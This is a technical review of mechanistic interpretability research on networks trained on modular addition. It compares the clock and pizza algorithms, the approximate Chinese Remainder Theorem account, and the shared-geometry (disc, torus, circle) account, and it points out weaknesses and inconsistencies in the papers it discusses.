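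Some rejected networks may contain good circles. When two circles are about equally large, principal component analysis has no basis for separating them, so each component can blend two frequencies. An even blend scores only 0.5, even though the circles are intact. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared principal components with a Fourier transform on the embedding of an MLP trained on modular addition. They found that the Fourier transform showed the circles more clearly and concluded that principal components only loosely approximate them.

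McCracken and colleagues similarly attribute the Lissajous-like shapes to plotting components that come from groups of neurons with different frequencies. This explains how the curves look but not fully why they were rejected. The circularity score is computed for each component separately, without testing whether two components form a circle, so pure waves of different frequencies would pass. The rejected networks must therefore have components that are not pure waves, either because frequencies are blended or because the networks have learned something else. The 34.31% is best read as a lower bound on the share of one-layer networks that place numbers on circles.

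### Networks with no attention at all

In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues trained MLPs on the same task, with embeddings and hidden layers of 256 units. Two designs add the embeddings of a and b, one with a single ReLU layer and the other with two. The networks with two layers were more pizza-like, with lower distance irrelevance and higher circularity. A third design, which applies the first linear layer to each embedding before adding, gave almost the same results as the two-layer one. This agreement adds no evidence, because the two designs compute the same thing except that one adds a constant twice.

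The group attributed the difference between one-layer and two-layer networks to the extra linear layer, and a close look at one two-layer network supports this explanation. Removing its second ReLU left accuracy at 100% and slightly improved the training objective, so the second layer was acting as purely linear. Most of the pizza computation happened in the first layer, where 44 neurons served the largest circle and together approximated the doubling of the midpoint's angle.

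Networks that concatenate the embeddings were more often non-circular, and their distance irrelevance was generally very high, like a clock's, even though they have no attention to multiply with. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later found that networks that add the embeddings and networks that concatenate them were at nearly opposite extremes on both scores. So attention is evidently not the only thing that can move a network away from the pizza's scores. When Zhong's group isolated the circles of one concatenating network, the logits resembled a clock's but did not quite match, and the group did not explain the difference.

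Adding embeddings from one shared table forces a network to treat a and b alike, but adding embeddings from separate tables does not. With 256 dimensions and only 59 numbers, separate tables allow each neuron any response to a plus any response to b, exactly as concatenation does. The group tried an adding network with separate tables, and it behaved much like the ordinary adding network. Since this network can compute the same functions as one that concatenates, the gap between them must come from which solutions training tends to reach.

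## The case for one abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* (NeurIPS 2025), McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas reflect a single abstract algorithm, meaning a plan that fixes the main steps of a computation and leaves the details open. They compare it to breadth-first search, which explores a network of linked points by visiting all the neighbors of a starting point, then all the neighbors of those, and so on. One programmer may track the points in a linked list and another in a queue. The compiled programs can look quite different, but both carry out breadth-first search. Similarly, the group accepts that neural networks may compute their intermediate quantities with "very different pizza or clock circuits," but argues that these circuits serve the same plan, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem (aCRT).

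### Adding by remainders

The exact Chinese Remainder Theorem breaks one large modular sum into several small ones when the modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. For example, 50 + 51 = 101, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 91. Modulo 7, the two inputs are 1 and 2, so their sum is 3. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, so their sum is 23, which leaves a remainder of 10.

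These two small results are enough to recover the answer. Thirteen of the numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 after division by 7: 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on up to 87. Seven leave a remainder of 10 after division by 13: 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. The only number on both lists is 10, and the theorem guarantees there is always exactly one such number. (The preprint's main text misprints 13 as 3 here, but its appendix has the right number.) Each list is a coset, the set of all numbers that share a remainder after division by some divisor of n.

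A wave can pick out a coset. With n = 91, the wave of frequency 7 is cos(2π·7a/91) = cos(2πa/13), which depends only on a's remainder modulo 13. Likewise, the wave of frequency 13 depends only on the remainder modulo 7. A network that used just these two frequencies could add by the exact theorem. If it scored each candidate by the sum of the two waves, as in the clock formula, the right answer 10 would score 2. The number 24 would score nearly as high, 1.89, because its remainder is right modulo 7 and off by only one modulo 13.

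McCracken and colleagues initially expected networks to use exact cosets whenever the modulus had suitable factors. In early experiments, the networks did seem to favor frequencies that divide the modulus. But a network often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that shared no factor with the modulus, and the neurons at both kinds of frequency behaved alike. Networks also learn to add just as well modulo 59, which is prime and so has no useful cosets. The researchers concluded that they needed a looser notion of a coset.

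### Simple neurons and step sizes

The building block of the theory is the simple neuron. It has one frequency f and two phases, s_A for the first input and s_B for the second, and three waves describe its connections:

- Input from a: cos(2πf(a − s_A)/n)
- Input from b: cos(2πf(b − s_B)/n)
- Weight on the logit for c: α·cos(2πf(c − s_A − s_B)/n), where α is a positive constant

The neuron adds its two inputs, applies ReLU and contributes to every logit in proportion to the third wave. It responds most strongly when a = s_A and b = s_B. It then adds most to the logit for s_A + s_B, the correct answer for that pair.

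Neurons of different frequencies look unrelated when plotted against the numbers in their usual order. The group makes them comparable by finding which numbers are neighbors on a neuron's own circle. With g for the greatest common divisor of f and n, the step size d is the number that satisfies

d · (f/g) = 1 modulo n/g.

Moving from a to a + d then advances the wave by the smallest possible amount.

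When n = 66 and f = 11, g is 11 and n/g is 6, so d = 1 and the wave is cos(2πa/6). The numbers 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60 all get the value 1, so the neuron responds to them identically. Numbers with remainders of 1 or 5 modulo 6 get 0.5, those with remainders of 2 or 4 get −0.5, and those with a remainder of 3 get −1. The wave is therefore positive on three whole cosets, those with remainders of 5, 0 and 1.

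When n = 59 and f = 15, which have no common factor, the step size is 4, because 15 × 4 = 60, which is 1 modulo 59. At a = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the wave takes the values 1, −0.03, −1.00, 0.08 and 0.99. On the circle, 4 is right next to 0, while 1 is about a quarter of a turn away. A neuron that is strongly active at a is therefore strongly active at a + 4 and a − 4. From the peak at 0, the response weakens gradually with each step of 4 (0.98 at 8, 0.95 at 12) and stays positive for 14 steps in either direction.

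Frequency 15 comes from Model A, the published pizza model. Zhong's group labelled its circle 44, which refers to the same circle because 15 and 44 are negatives of each other modulo 59.

Relabelling the numbers in order of these steps gives every neuron the same frequency. If h(x) = cos(2π·15x/59), the remapped wave is g(x) = h(4x) = cos(2πx/59), which rises and falls once. (The definition in the 2025 paper puts the factor on the wrong side, g(4x) = h(x), which would give frequency 48 instead of 1.) Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues apply the same remapping to both inputs, replacing (a, b) with (d·a, d·b).

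An approximate coset is a run of such neighbors (c, c ± d, c ± 2d and so on) for some number of steps in each direction. For n = 66, each step leads to another exact coset. For n = 59, the set {0, ±4, ±8} acts as a coset, although its members are only similar to one another.

### From one neuron to an answer

Theorem 4.4 states that a simple neuron in the first layer is active on an approximate coset containing the correct answer, because its inputs are concentrated on approximate cosets containing a and b. Neurons in later layers work with weighted sums of these responses.

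The proof takes a few lines. The wave in a is close to its peak only if a is a small number of steps, say m, from s_A, so that a = s_A + m·d. In the same way, b = s_B + m'·d for some small m'. Adding the two gives

a + b = (s_A + s_B) + (m + m')·d.

The answer is therefore only m + m' steps from the number whose logit the neuron raises most. Suppose a neuron with n = 59 and f = 15 has phases 10 and 20, so it raises the logit of 30 most. The inputs a = 14 and b = 28 are one and two steps from the phases, and the neuron receives 1.97 out of a possible 2. The right answer, 42, is three steps from 30, and the neuron's weight on it is 95% of the maximum.

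The argument is less convincing for weak responses. If a and b are both 13 steps from the phases in the same direction, the neuron still receives a small positive input of 0.37. But it lowers the logit of the right answer, which is then 26 steps from 30, nearly on the opposite side of the circle. The theorem covers this case because an approximate coset may be as long as the whole cycle, so the definition may be too general. In practice, the network depends on strong responses outweighing weak ones.

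The neurons in a frequency cluster share a frequency but have different phases. For any input pair (a, b), the neurons whose phases lie close to that pair are the most active, and together they raise the logits around a + b. McCracken's group models the cluster's total contribution to the logit for c as a multiple of cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n). When the researchers raised both inputs by 2 in one MLP trained on addition modulo 91, each cluster's pattern of contributions shifted by about 4, as expected from this formula. The match was only approximate, and it was worse for a cluster of only four neurons.

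In the abstract algorithm, a network uses on the order of log n frequencies. For each frequency, it has a cluster of simple neurons whose phases pick out the approximate cosets that contain the answer. The network adds up the contributions of all the clusters and outputs the candidate with the highest total. The exact theorem intersects sets, so a candidate is either in or out, whereas the approximate version adds graded scores, so a candidate must score well at every frequency to be chosen.

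### Why a handful of frequencies is enough

The exact theorem never needs many small sums, because a number n has at most log₂ n prime factors. Theorem 4.7 gives a similar limit for approximate cosets. It assumes that a network picks m frequencies at random and scores candidate c by the sum of cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n) over those frequencies. The right answer then scores m. The theorem says how large m must be for the right answer to beat every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ:

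m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 8.16 + 3.22 = 11.37 and the denominator is 2.45. Their ratio is 4.65, so the network needs five frequencies. With five random frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and has at least a 90% chance of scoring more than 0.5 above every wrong answer.

The logarithm arises from the way frequencies eliminate rivals. A wrong answer that is off by some amount is dangerous only if every wave is close to a peak at that amount. The derivation treats each choice of m frequencies as a point in an m-dimensional cube and measures how much of the cube is dangerous for each possible error. Errors of +1 and −1 score the same, as do +2 and −2, so there are about n/2 cases to add up. The total chance of failure comes to roughly

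(n/2) × (2.718·δ/π)^(m/2).

With δ = 0.1, each additional frequency multiplies this number by 0.29. For n = 59, it starts at 29.5 and falls to 0.22 with four frequencies and 0.065 with five, which is below the permitted 0.1. A larger modulus means proportionally more rivals, but each frequency still removes the same fraction of them, so multiplying n by ten adds only about 1.9 to the number of frequencies required.

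| Modulus | Frequencies required (ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.1) | Distinct frequencies available |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5 | 29 |
| 499 | 7 | 249 |
| 4,999 | 9 | 2,499 |

The correct answer's lead δm is proportional to the number of frequencies, and so to log n. When the network converts logits into probabilities, a lead of x makes a wrong answer e^x times less likely than the correct one. Each wrong answer's probability therefore shrinks as a power of 1/n.

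The theorem is better evidence for how the number of frequencies grows with n than for any particular count. Its derivation approximates each cosine by a parabola near the peak and simplifies the volume formula at the end. Without that simplification, four frequencies would be enough for n = 59. The count also depends on ρ and δ. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156, the condition becomes m > ln n, but McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which values best describe a real network.

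A more awkward problem is that the theory is meant to cover both kinds of network, but the score in the theorem is the clock's logit. A pizza's logit also contains the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which can reduce a frequency's contribution almost to zero for some pairs. A network with pizza logits may therefore need either more frequencies than the formula implies or the accompanying circles that Zhong's group and Yip's group found.

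### Do real neurons fit the model?

The theory assumes that trained neurons are simple, and most of the experiments test this assumption. In one, the group trained 500 one-layer networks on addition modulo 59 for every combination of architecture (MLP, uniform attention and trainable attention) and width (512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 neurons). They kept only the networks with essentially perfect accuracy and fitted waves to the input of each neuron. A single frequency described most neurons well in all three architectures. Some neurons in the narrower networks also had a smaller wave of a second frequency, which faded as width increased.

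The networks of Zhong and Yip had 512 neurons, at the narrow end of this range. Yip's group found that the small second wave usually had twice the frequency of the first and compensated for the input pairs on which the pizza algorithm is weak. A fit that omits this wave may match a neuron's input very closely and still miss something that affects the logits.

Replacing the neurons' real inputs with the fitted waves is a stronger test than measuring the fit alone. The researchers trained MLPs and both kinds of transformer with one to four layers of 1,024 neurons, over a grid of ten learning rates and many weight decay strengths from 0.00000001 to 0.001. For each combination, they trained ten networks with different seeds, made the replacement, and measured accuracy again. A combination passed only if all ten networks still got everything right, and a large part of the grid passed.

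Sums of a wave in a and a wave in b were enough in every layer of the MLPs, but only in the first layer of the transformers. Later transformer layers also needed waves in a + b.

The first-layer result is hard to reconcile with a pure clock. If attention had already added the angles, the first-layer neurons would receive waves such as cos(w(a+b)). Over the whole addition table, such a wave is uncorrelated with any wave in a alone or in b alone, so the best simple-neuron fit would explain none of it. Replacing the neurons would then ruin the network's performance. Trainable-attention networks still worked after the replacement, which is the best evidence in the paper that their neurons receive much the same kind of input as those of uniform-attention networks. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues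 report the same first-layer pattern across seeds, depths and training settings.

The group also examined the two models that Zhong's group had published. They took one neuron from Model A, one from Model B and one from an MLP, held b at 5 and plotted each neuron's input as a varied. After remapping, all three plots showed a single wave of frequency 1. This shows that one frequency dominates each neuron, but it can't settle the dispute. With b fixed, cos(w(a+b)) is also a single wave in a, so a pure clock would produce the same plots. Remapping also gives any two single-frequency neurons the same frequency by design.

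Further plots show three clusters in each published model. In both models, each cluster raises the logits on approximate cosets, and the sum over clusters is largest at the correct answer. In Model A's frequency-15 cluster, the wave's peaks are 59/15 ≈ 3.93 apart, so a step of 4 from one strong response leads to another.

Some neurons do not fit the model. In about a quarter of the MLPs trained modulo 91, the researchers found "fine-tuning" neurons, which combine several multiples of one frequency, such as 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42. One network they studied closely had two clusters of four such neurons each. Deleting either cluster barely changed accuracy, so these neurons seem to refine an answer that the simple neurons have already computed.

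### Counting frequencies as the modulus grows

If networks follow the aCRT, the number of frequencies they learn should rise slowly with the modulus n. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained MLPs with moduli from 3 to 4,999 and transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013, including primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts very closely for all three architectures. They also report that the curves for the two kinds of transformer have nearly identical constants. This supports a common scheme, since Zhong's account of the two algorithms does not require them to use the same number of frequencies.

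The experiment increased the networks' width along with the modulus, however. The MLPs had eight neurons for every unit of n, and the transformers' embeddings also grew with n. In separate runs by the same researchers, wider networks tended to learn fewer frequencies, so some of the slow growth could come from the extra width. The researchers' runs at fixed widths from 128 to about 8,200 neurons reduce this worry, because the number of frequencies stayed within a logarithmic limit at each width.

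Adding layers also lowered the counts slightly, even though the deeper networks had larger margins between right and wrong answers. McCracken and colleagues suggest that simple neurons in later layers repeat the first layer's calculation, which further strengthens the right answer without requiring new frequencies. They compare this to an error-correcting code, in which redundant copies protect a message against noise.

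Unlike the other networks, an MLP with one hidden layer and no embedding table learns all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. It receives each number as a list of n entries, with a 1 in that number's place and zeros elsewhere. Adding either an embedding table or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, as the group showed for moduli from 59 to 66.

The theorem doesn't predict this drop. It shows that a few frequencies are enough for a comfortable margin, while earlier work had proved that using all of them gives the largest margin. The group says it does not know why the drop occurs. The final abstract therefore limits the logarithmic claim to networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer.

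### A taste for exact cosets

If a network is approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, it might use exact cosets where they exist. The modulus 66 = 2 × 3 × 11 is a good test. Frequency 33 gives the remainder modulo 2, frequency 22 the remainder modulo 3, and frequency 6 the remainder modulo 11. A network with only these three frequencies could implement the theorem exactly.

McCracken's group trained 5,000 networks with one or four hidden layers on this modulus and counted the frequencies they learned. All the architectures learned exact-coset frequencies more often than other frequencies. MLP clusters at frequencies 22 and 33 also contained far fewer neurons than usual, and the simple-neuron model fitted them more closely. The group regards this as strong evidence for the aCRT.

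For n = 91, however, the networks showed no preference for multiples of 7 or 13, the frequencies that correspond to exact cosets. Across 100,000 MLPs, each of the 45 frequencies appeared about 10,000 times. The distribution was just as even for the prime modulus 89. The average for n = 91 was still about 4.5 frequencies per network, close to ln 91.

The preference at 66 may have a simpler cause. A wave that takes only two or three values needs few neurons to represent it, whereas the exact cosets of 91 require waves with seven or thirteen values. This would explain the preference for frequencies 22 and 33, but not the preference for frequency 6 in networks with trainable attention, since that wave takes eleven values.

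The even counts at modulus 91 weaken the claim that training pushes networks toward the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem, but they don't undermine the aCRT itself. They led the researchers to define approximate cosets, because networks seemed to handle prime and composite moduli alike.

Cosets also appear in a very different task. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues trained one-hidden-layer networks to combine permutations (reorderings) of five or six objects. They found that the networks had learned to break up the calculation using the task's subgroups, which are smaller sets of permutations that are closed under combination. Chughtai and colleagues had earlier explained such networks differently, as multiplying matrices that represent the permutations.

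McCracken and colleagues use the coset result to extend their hypothesis, conjecturing that networks trained on any group operation will learn exact or approximate cosets. The two tasks are at opposite extremes, since cyclic groups of prime order have the least internal structure and permutation groups contain every finite group. Agreement between them is therefore interesting, but the 2025 paper tested nothing in between. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (2026) has since studied one intermediate family, using networks that add lists of numbers entry by entry, modulo the same prime.

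### Networks whose embeddings are not circular

One objection to calling this scheme universal is that most of the successful networks Zhong et al. trained did not have circular embeddings by their test. If these networks never place the numbers on circles, a scheme built from waves would seem to cover only a minority of successful networks.

McCracken's group replies that the embedding table is the wrong place to look. A simple neuron never uses a whole circle. It needs only a single wave, which it obtains as a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. In Appendix D, the researchers start with the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by the angle 2πfa/n, and show that projecting one of its columns onto a line gives

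cos(2πfa/n)·cos(2πfs/n) + sin(2πfa/n)·sin(2πfs/n) = cos(2πf(a − s)/n).

This is exactly the input wave of a simple neuron with phase s. They conclude that embeddings may hold projections of the rotation with different phases and sizes, instead of the rotation itself.

Suppose one direction in the embedding holds cos(wa) and another holds cos(wa − 60°). Plotted against each other, they form an ellipse. But cos(wa − 60°) equals 0.5·cos(wa) + 0.87·sin(wa), so subtracting half of the first coordinate leaves a multiple of sin(wa). A neuron can therefore combine these two directions into a wave of any phase, just as it could if they formed a circle. The shape of the plot depends on how the network stores the waves.

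To support the reply, the group compared networks trained on small batches of examples with networks trained on the full set at once. With small batches, about 5% of the embedding weights lay outside the range from −1 to 1, and some exceeded 2. The researchers found no other significant difference in what the networks had learned. Since no entry of a rotation matrix can be larger than 1, the embeddings do not store unscaled rotation matrices. This is a fairly modest conclusion, because a perfect circle of radius 2 would also have entries above 1, and the algebra gives the reply stronger support.

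The group argues that the looping plots in the 2023 paper mix components of different frequencies. Its main evidence is an MLP trained modulo 91, with clusters at frequencies 35, 25, 8 and 42. The first two principal components of the MLP's embedding both had frequency 35 and formed a circle of 13 points, each standing for seven numbers with the same remainder modulo 13. The third and fourth had frequency 8 and formed another circle. Plotting the first against the third gave a looping, non-circular curve. But the example comes from the group's own network, so it does not establish that the networks Zhong's group rejected were of this kind.

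The replacement experiments give better reason to think that the scheme extends to networks with non-circular embeddings. Networks passed on accuracy alone, whether or not their embeddings were circular, and a combination of settings passed only if all ten of its networks did. If non-circular embeddings were anywhere near as common there as in Zhong's sweeps, many of the networks that passed must have had them. But the training settings differed, so the rate may have too. Running the same replacement test on the networks that Zhong's group excluded would answer the objection directly.

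## The case for one shared geometry

McCracken and colleagues allowed that clocks and pizzas could be different circuits that serve one scheme. In their ICLR 2026 paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, then made the stronger claim that both kinds of transformer form the same internal shapes, and that these shapes are the pizza's. They accept that the clock is possible in theory but conclude that it "does not occur naturally in practice." If they are right, the two kinds of transformer are no longer a counterexample to the universality hypothesis.

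The group compares four architectures that add modulo 59 and look up both inputs in a single embedding table: a transformer with uniform attention, a transformer with trainable attention, and two perceptrons, MLP-Add and MLP-Concat. MLP-Add adds the two embeddings, and MLP-Concat concatenates them. Each network trained on 90% of the addition table. The trainable-attention networks had three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of the uniform-attention ones, so attention may not be the only cause of small differences between them.

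The group studies whole frequency clusters rather than single neurons. A cluster of 200 neurons, for example, receives 200 inputs for each pair (a, b), and these are the coordinates of a point in a 200-dimensional space. The points for all 3,481 pairs form a shape that the group calls the cluster's representation manifold. The group asks whether this manifold is the same in different networks.

### A disc or a torus

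Theorem 4.1 gives the exact shape for a first-layer cluster of simple neurons, the model that McCracken and colleagues had found to fit the first layer well. Write θa for the angle 2πfa/n, and let φ and ψ be a neuron's phases for a and b, expressed as angles. The neuron's input is then

cos(θa − φ) + cos(θb − ψ).

All neurons in the cluster share the frequency f, so they differ only in φ and ψ.

Suppose that each neuron has equal phases (φ = ψ), although the phase varies from one neuron to the next. The formula for the cosine of a difference turns the input into

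(cos θa + cos θb)·cos φ + (sin θa + sin θb)·sin φ.

The two brackets depend on the pair (a, b) but not on the neuron, so every neuron receives a weighted sum of the same two numbers. The shape therefore lies in a plane, however many neurons the cluster has. The two numbers are twice the coordinates of the midpoint between a and b. Over all pairs, they fill the pizza, a disc of radius 2.

If φ and ψ vary independently, the terms no longer combine into two brackets, and the input is

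cos θa·cos φ + sin θa·sin φ + cos θb·cos ψ + sin θb·sin ψ.

Each neuron now mixes four shared numbers, the two coordinates of a's position on the circle and the two coordinates of b's. As a and b vary, the point given by these four numbers moves over a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with each input moving it around in a different direction. This torus needs four dimensions because its two circles are the same size and neither is bent around the other.

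To complete the proof, the group shows that the shapes really fill two and four dimensions. Phases that vary continuously almost never line up so exactly that the shape loses a dimension, provided that the cluster has enough neurons. (The theorem asks for at least two, but the torus needs at least four.)

Adding the torus's first coordinate to its third and its second to its fourth gives the disc, so the disc is a linear projection of the torus. The projection loses information because it sends (a, b) and (b, a) to the same point, while the torus has a separate point for every pair. It also changes the distances from the center, which are all equal on the torus. On the disc, the point for (a, b) is 2·|cos((θa − θb)/2)| from the center, which is twice the factor that weakens the pizza's logits. For the pair 40 and 11 at frequency 3, this distance is only 0.16.

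| Shape | Coordinates of the pair (a, b) | Dimensions | Distinct points when n = 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc (pizza) | cos θa + cos θb, sin θa + sin θb | 2 | 1,770 |
| Torus | cos θa, sin θa, cos θb, sin θb | 4 | 3,481 |
| Circle (clock) | cos(θa + θb), sin(θa + θb) | 2 | 59 |

Some architectures force or nearly force equal phases, regardless of training. MLP-Add passes on only the sum of the two embeddings, so each neuron must respond to a and b in the same way, with equal phases. This argument resembles Lemma A.1, in which Zhong et al. derived the pizza's weakening factor from the same symmetry. Uniform attention nearly forces equal phases too. Trainable attention is the real test of whether networks learn equal phases, because a head can weight a and b differently for every pair.

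The theorem's two cases don't cover phases that are close but not equal, which trained neurons may have, but the algebra extends easily to them. Suppose that the phases cover the circle evenly, the two waves are equally strong, and the difference φ − ψ is distributed symmetrically around zero. Then the disc's two dimensions account for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the cluster's variance, where ρ is the average of cos(φ − ψ) over the cluster. This share is 100% for equal phases and 50% for independent ones.

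### The published clock model

Moisescu-Pareja's group used principal component analysis, which Zhong's group had applied to embeddings, to measure how much of a cluster's variance lies along each of its main directions. They examined one frequency cluster from each architecture. For the two transformers, they used the trained models that Zhong's group had published as examples of the pizza and clock circuits.

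In the pizza model, the clock model and MLP-Add, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance. In MLP-Concat, four components explained about 25% each, as expected if the phases were independent. A share above 99% means ρ is above 0.98, so the two phases of a typical neuron in the clock model's cluster differ by less than about 11 degrees, or two of the 59 steps around the circle.

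The percentage alone does not distinguish a pizza from a clock, because two components would also explain everything if attention had already added the angles and the neurons received waves in a + b. In that case, however, the 3,481 points would fall on only 59 positions around a circle, one for each sum. In the published clock model they spread over a disc, almost exactly as in the pizza model. This is the most direct evidence against the 2023 account, because it comes from the network that Zhong's group chose to illustrate the clock, but it covers only one cluster, at frequency 21.

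The group also added up the post-ReLU outputs of all the neurons in each cluster for every pair of inputs a and b. In MLP-Add and both transformers, the total was largest when a and b were equal and shrank as they moved apart on the circle. In MLP-Concat, it was nearly the same for all pairs. Both patterns follow from the shapes. When the phases are equal and evenly spread, the total is proportional to a pair's distance from the center of the disc, whereas on the torus all pairs are equally far from the center.

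The group infers from this that the clock model's logits must also depend on a − b, because the weights from neurons to logits are the same for every input. This doesn't follow, because a dependence on a − b in the neurons' total output can cancel out in the logits, where each neuron has its own positive or negative weight. For example, the logits of the uniform-attention network that Yip's group analysed fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula. Zhong and colleagues also saw no clear dependence on a − b in the clock model's logits. So a network can have a disc in its first layer and still produce clock-like logits.

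### Phases across many seeds

The group trained networks with one hidden layer from many seeds to test whether the pattern holds beyond single examples. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most strongly, which gives its two phases. They call the collected pairs a phase alignment distribution. If each neuron's two phases are equal, the pairs lie on the line a = b. The group repeated the measurement using each neuron's center of mass, the average position of its activity over all pairs, because noise can easily shift a single peak.

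In MLP-Add, the neurons lay exactly on the diagonal. Those of the two transformers clustered tightly around it, with slightly more spread under trainable attention. MLP-Concat's neurons were widely scattered. The small spread under uniform attention is a little surprising, since that network is supposed to just add. This may be because the answer position already holds b's embedding, so b enters the sum once more than a does.

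The group then compared the distributions by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This measure compares how similar points are within each of two samples with how similar they are across the samples, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The paper's appendix gives these values:

| Architectures compared | MMD, strongest activation | MMD, center of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform and trainable attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
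| MLP-Add and uniform attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| MLP-Add and trainable attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Trainable attention and MLP-Concat | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Uniform attention and MLP-Concat | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 | 0.261 |

The two transformers are closer to each other than either is to a perceptron. Every difference in the table is statistically significant under permutation tests, which reshuffle the points between the two samples. These tests add little, because with 20,000 points in each sample even a trivial difference would be significant, and neurons from the same network are not independent observations. Trainable attention is a little further from MLP-Add than uniform attention is, and a little nearer to MLP-Concat. Learned attention does seem to move networks away from the pure pizza circuit, as Zhong's group held, but only slightly.

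The paper is inconsistent about some details. Its main text gives the MMD between the two transformers as 0.0237 for the strongest activation and 0.0181 for the center of mass, both lower than the appendix's values. The main text reports 703 networks in total across all four architectures, while the appendix reports 703 of each, or 2,812 in total. The hidden layer has 1,024 neurons in the list of training settings but 512 in the description of one phase experiment. These discrepancies don't change which architectures are closest, but they would matter to anyone trying to reproduce the numbers.

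The group also measured how many steps each neuron lies from the diagonal and compared the distributions of these distances using MMD, with less consistent results. The transformers were again close to each other (0.071 for the strongest activation and 0.052 for the center of mass). By center of mass, however, MLP-Add was further from the two transformers (0.77 and 0.75) than MLP-Concat was (0.70 and 0.64). This is probably because MLP-Add's neurons all sit at distance zero, so even a slight spread makes another distribution look very different. The paper describes both transformers as very similar to MLP-Add, which fits the plots but not these figures. MMD also depends on the distance at which two points stop counting as similar. The group set this distance separately for each comparison, so small differences between rows deserve little weight.

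### Counting holes in deeper networks

Phase distributions describe only the first layer. For later layers and the logits, the researchers used topology, which studies the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. The first three Betti numbers count such features: separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows, in that order. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1).

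A finite set of points has no loops, so the group estimated these numbers with persistent homology. The method links points within some distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and counts the holes that last over a wide range of distances. The group applied it to networks with one, two and three hidden layers, using 100 seeds for each model.

In the first layer, MLP-Add and both transformers mostly gave discs, while MLP-Concat gave a torus. From the second layer on, MLP-Add and the transformers had either a disc or a circle, while MLP-Concat went directly from a torus to a circle. The two transformers were nearly identical at every layer, except that the one with trainable attention had discs in fewer of its later layers. A first-layer clock would have appeared as a circle with a wide hole, which the method should detect easily.

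The method is less reliable for the logits, which it sometimes reported as discs. In every such case the group checked by hand, the logits had a hole too small for the method to find. A pizza should produce small holes because its weakest pairs land almost at the center. When plotted by principal components, the logits of MLP-Add and the two transformers formed an annulus, a ring with a broad band, while those of MLP-Concat were closer to a thin circle.

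Betti numbers also ignore size and proportion. A thin circle and a broad ring both have Betti numbers (1, 1, 0), even if one network scores all pairs about equally and the other barely separates right from wrong answers on some of them. The matching Betti numbers show that the two transformers pass through the same sequence of shapes, but the evidence for geometric equivalence has to come from the component plots and the phases.

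### From the torus to the circle

The group ties the four architectures together with a hypothesis about the whole computation. Place a's position (x₁, x₂) and b's position (x₃, x₄) side by side, and the inputs form a torus. The answers form a circle. Modular addition is then the map

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃).

According to the torus-to-circle hypothesis, all four architectures approximate this one map and differ only in the intermediate shapes they produce. MLP-Concat keeps the torus in its first layer and then maps it directly to the circle. The other three first flatten the torus into a disc, which later steps open into a ring.

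The right-hand side is the clock's formula for the sine and cosine of a sum. In this sense every successful network with circular embeddings, including a pizza network, approximates the clock from end to end. This is close to restating the task, since the inputs already lie on circles and the answers have to wrap around. The hypothesis's substantive claim is about the shapes in between, and it could have been false. The clock's circle is not a linear projection of the torus, because its coordinates are products, so a first layer full of clock neurons would have fallen outside the family of shapes that the group proposes.

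Topology also helps to explain why the disc is harder to map to the circle than the torus is. Pairs with a = b lie on the disc's rim, and one trip around the rim takes the sum's angle through two full turns. No continuous function can map the whole disc to a circle while wrapping the rim around it twice. The function must therefore be discontinuous somewhere inside the disc, and in a pizza this happens at the center, where the two numbers are opposite each other. The torus has no such obstacle. The group therefore describes MLP-Concat as more efficient, since it needs only one nonlinear step to reach the circle.

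The equivalence holds among the two transformers and MLP-Add, but it doesn't extend to MLP-Concat, whose torus is topologically different from the disc the others learn. To include MLP-Concat, Moisescu-Pareja's group widens the definition of universality to cover networks that learn either a common shape or a linear projection of it.

Other research supports parts of this picture. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports that networks trained on modular addition learn two-dimensional circles in both the embeddings and the output weights. A general theory of classifiers predicts instead that a network will spread n classes evenly through n − 1 dimensions, or 58 dimensions for addition modulo 59. The result is independent evidence for the two ends of the map, but not for the disc in the middle. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic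 structure*, by a team that overlaps with Moisescu-Pareja's, describes tori in four dimensions in networks that add lists of numbers.

*Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026) uses the torus-to-circle map to predict which small changes to the embeddings will make a network give wrong answers. The most damaging changes were concentrated at the frequencies the network used, and attacks designed for one network worked on another to the extent that the two shared frequencies. These results match the predictions, but they do not favor the disc over the clock, because a clock and a pizza with the same frequencies would presumably both be vulnerable at those frequencies.

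### How far the theorem excludes the clock

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues remark that the clock cannot occur under the conditions of Theorem 4.1. This is true by definition, because the theorem assumes simple neurons and clock neurons are not simple. The theorem therefore rules out the clock only to the extent that the simple-neuron model fits, so the real argument is empirical.

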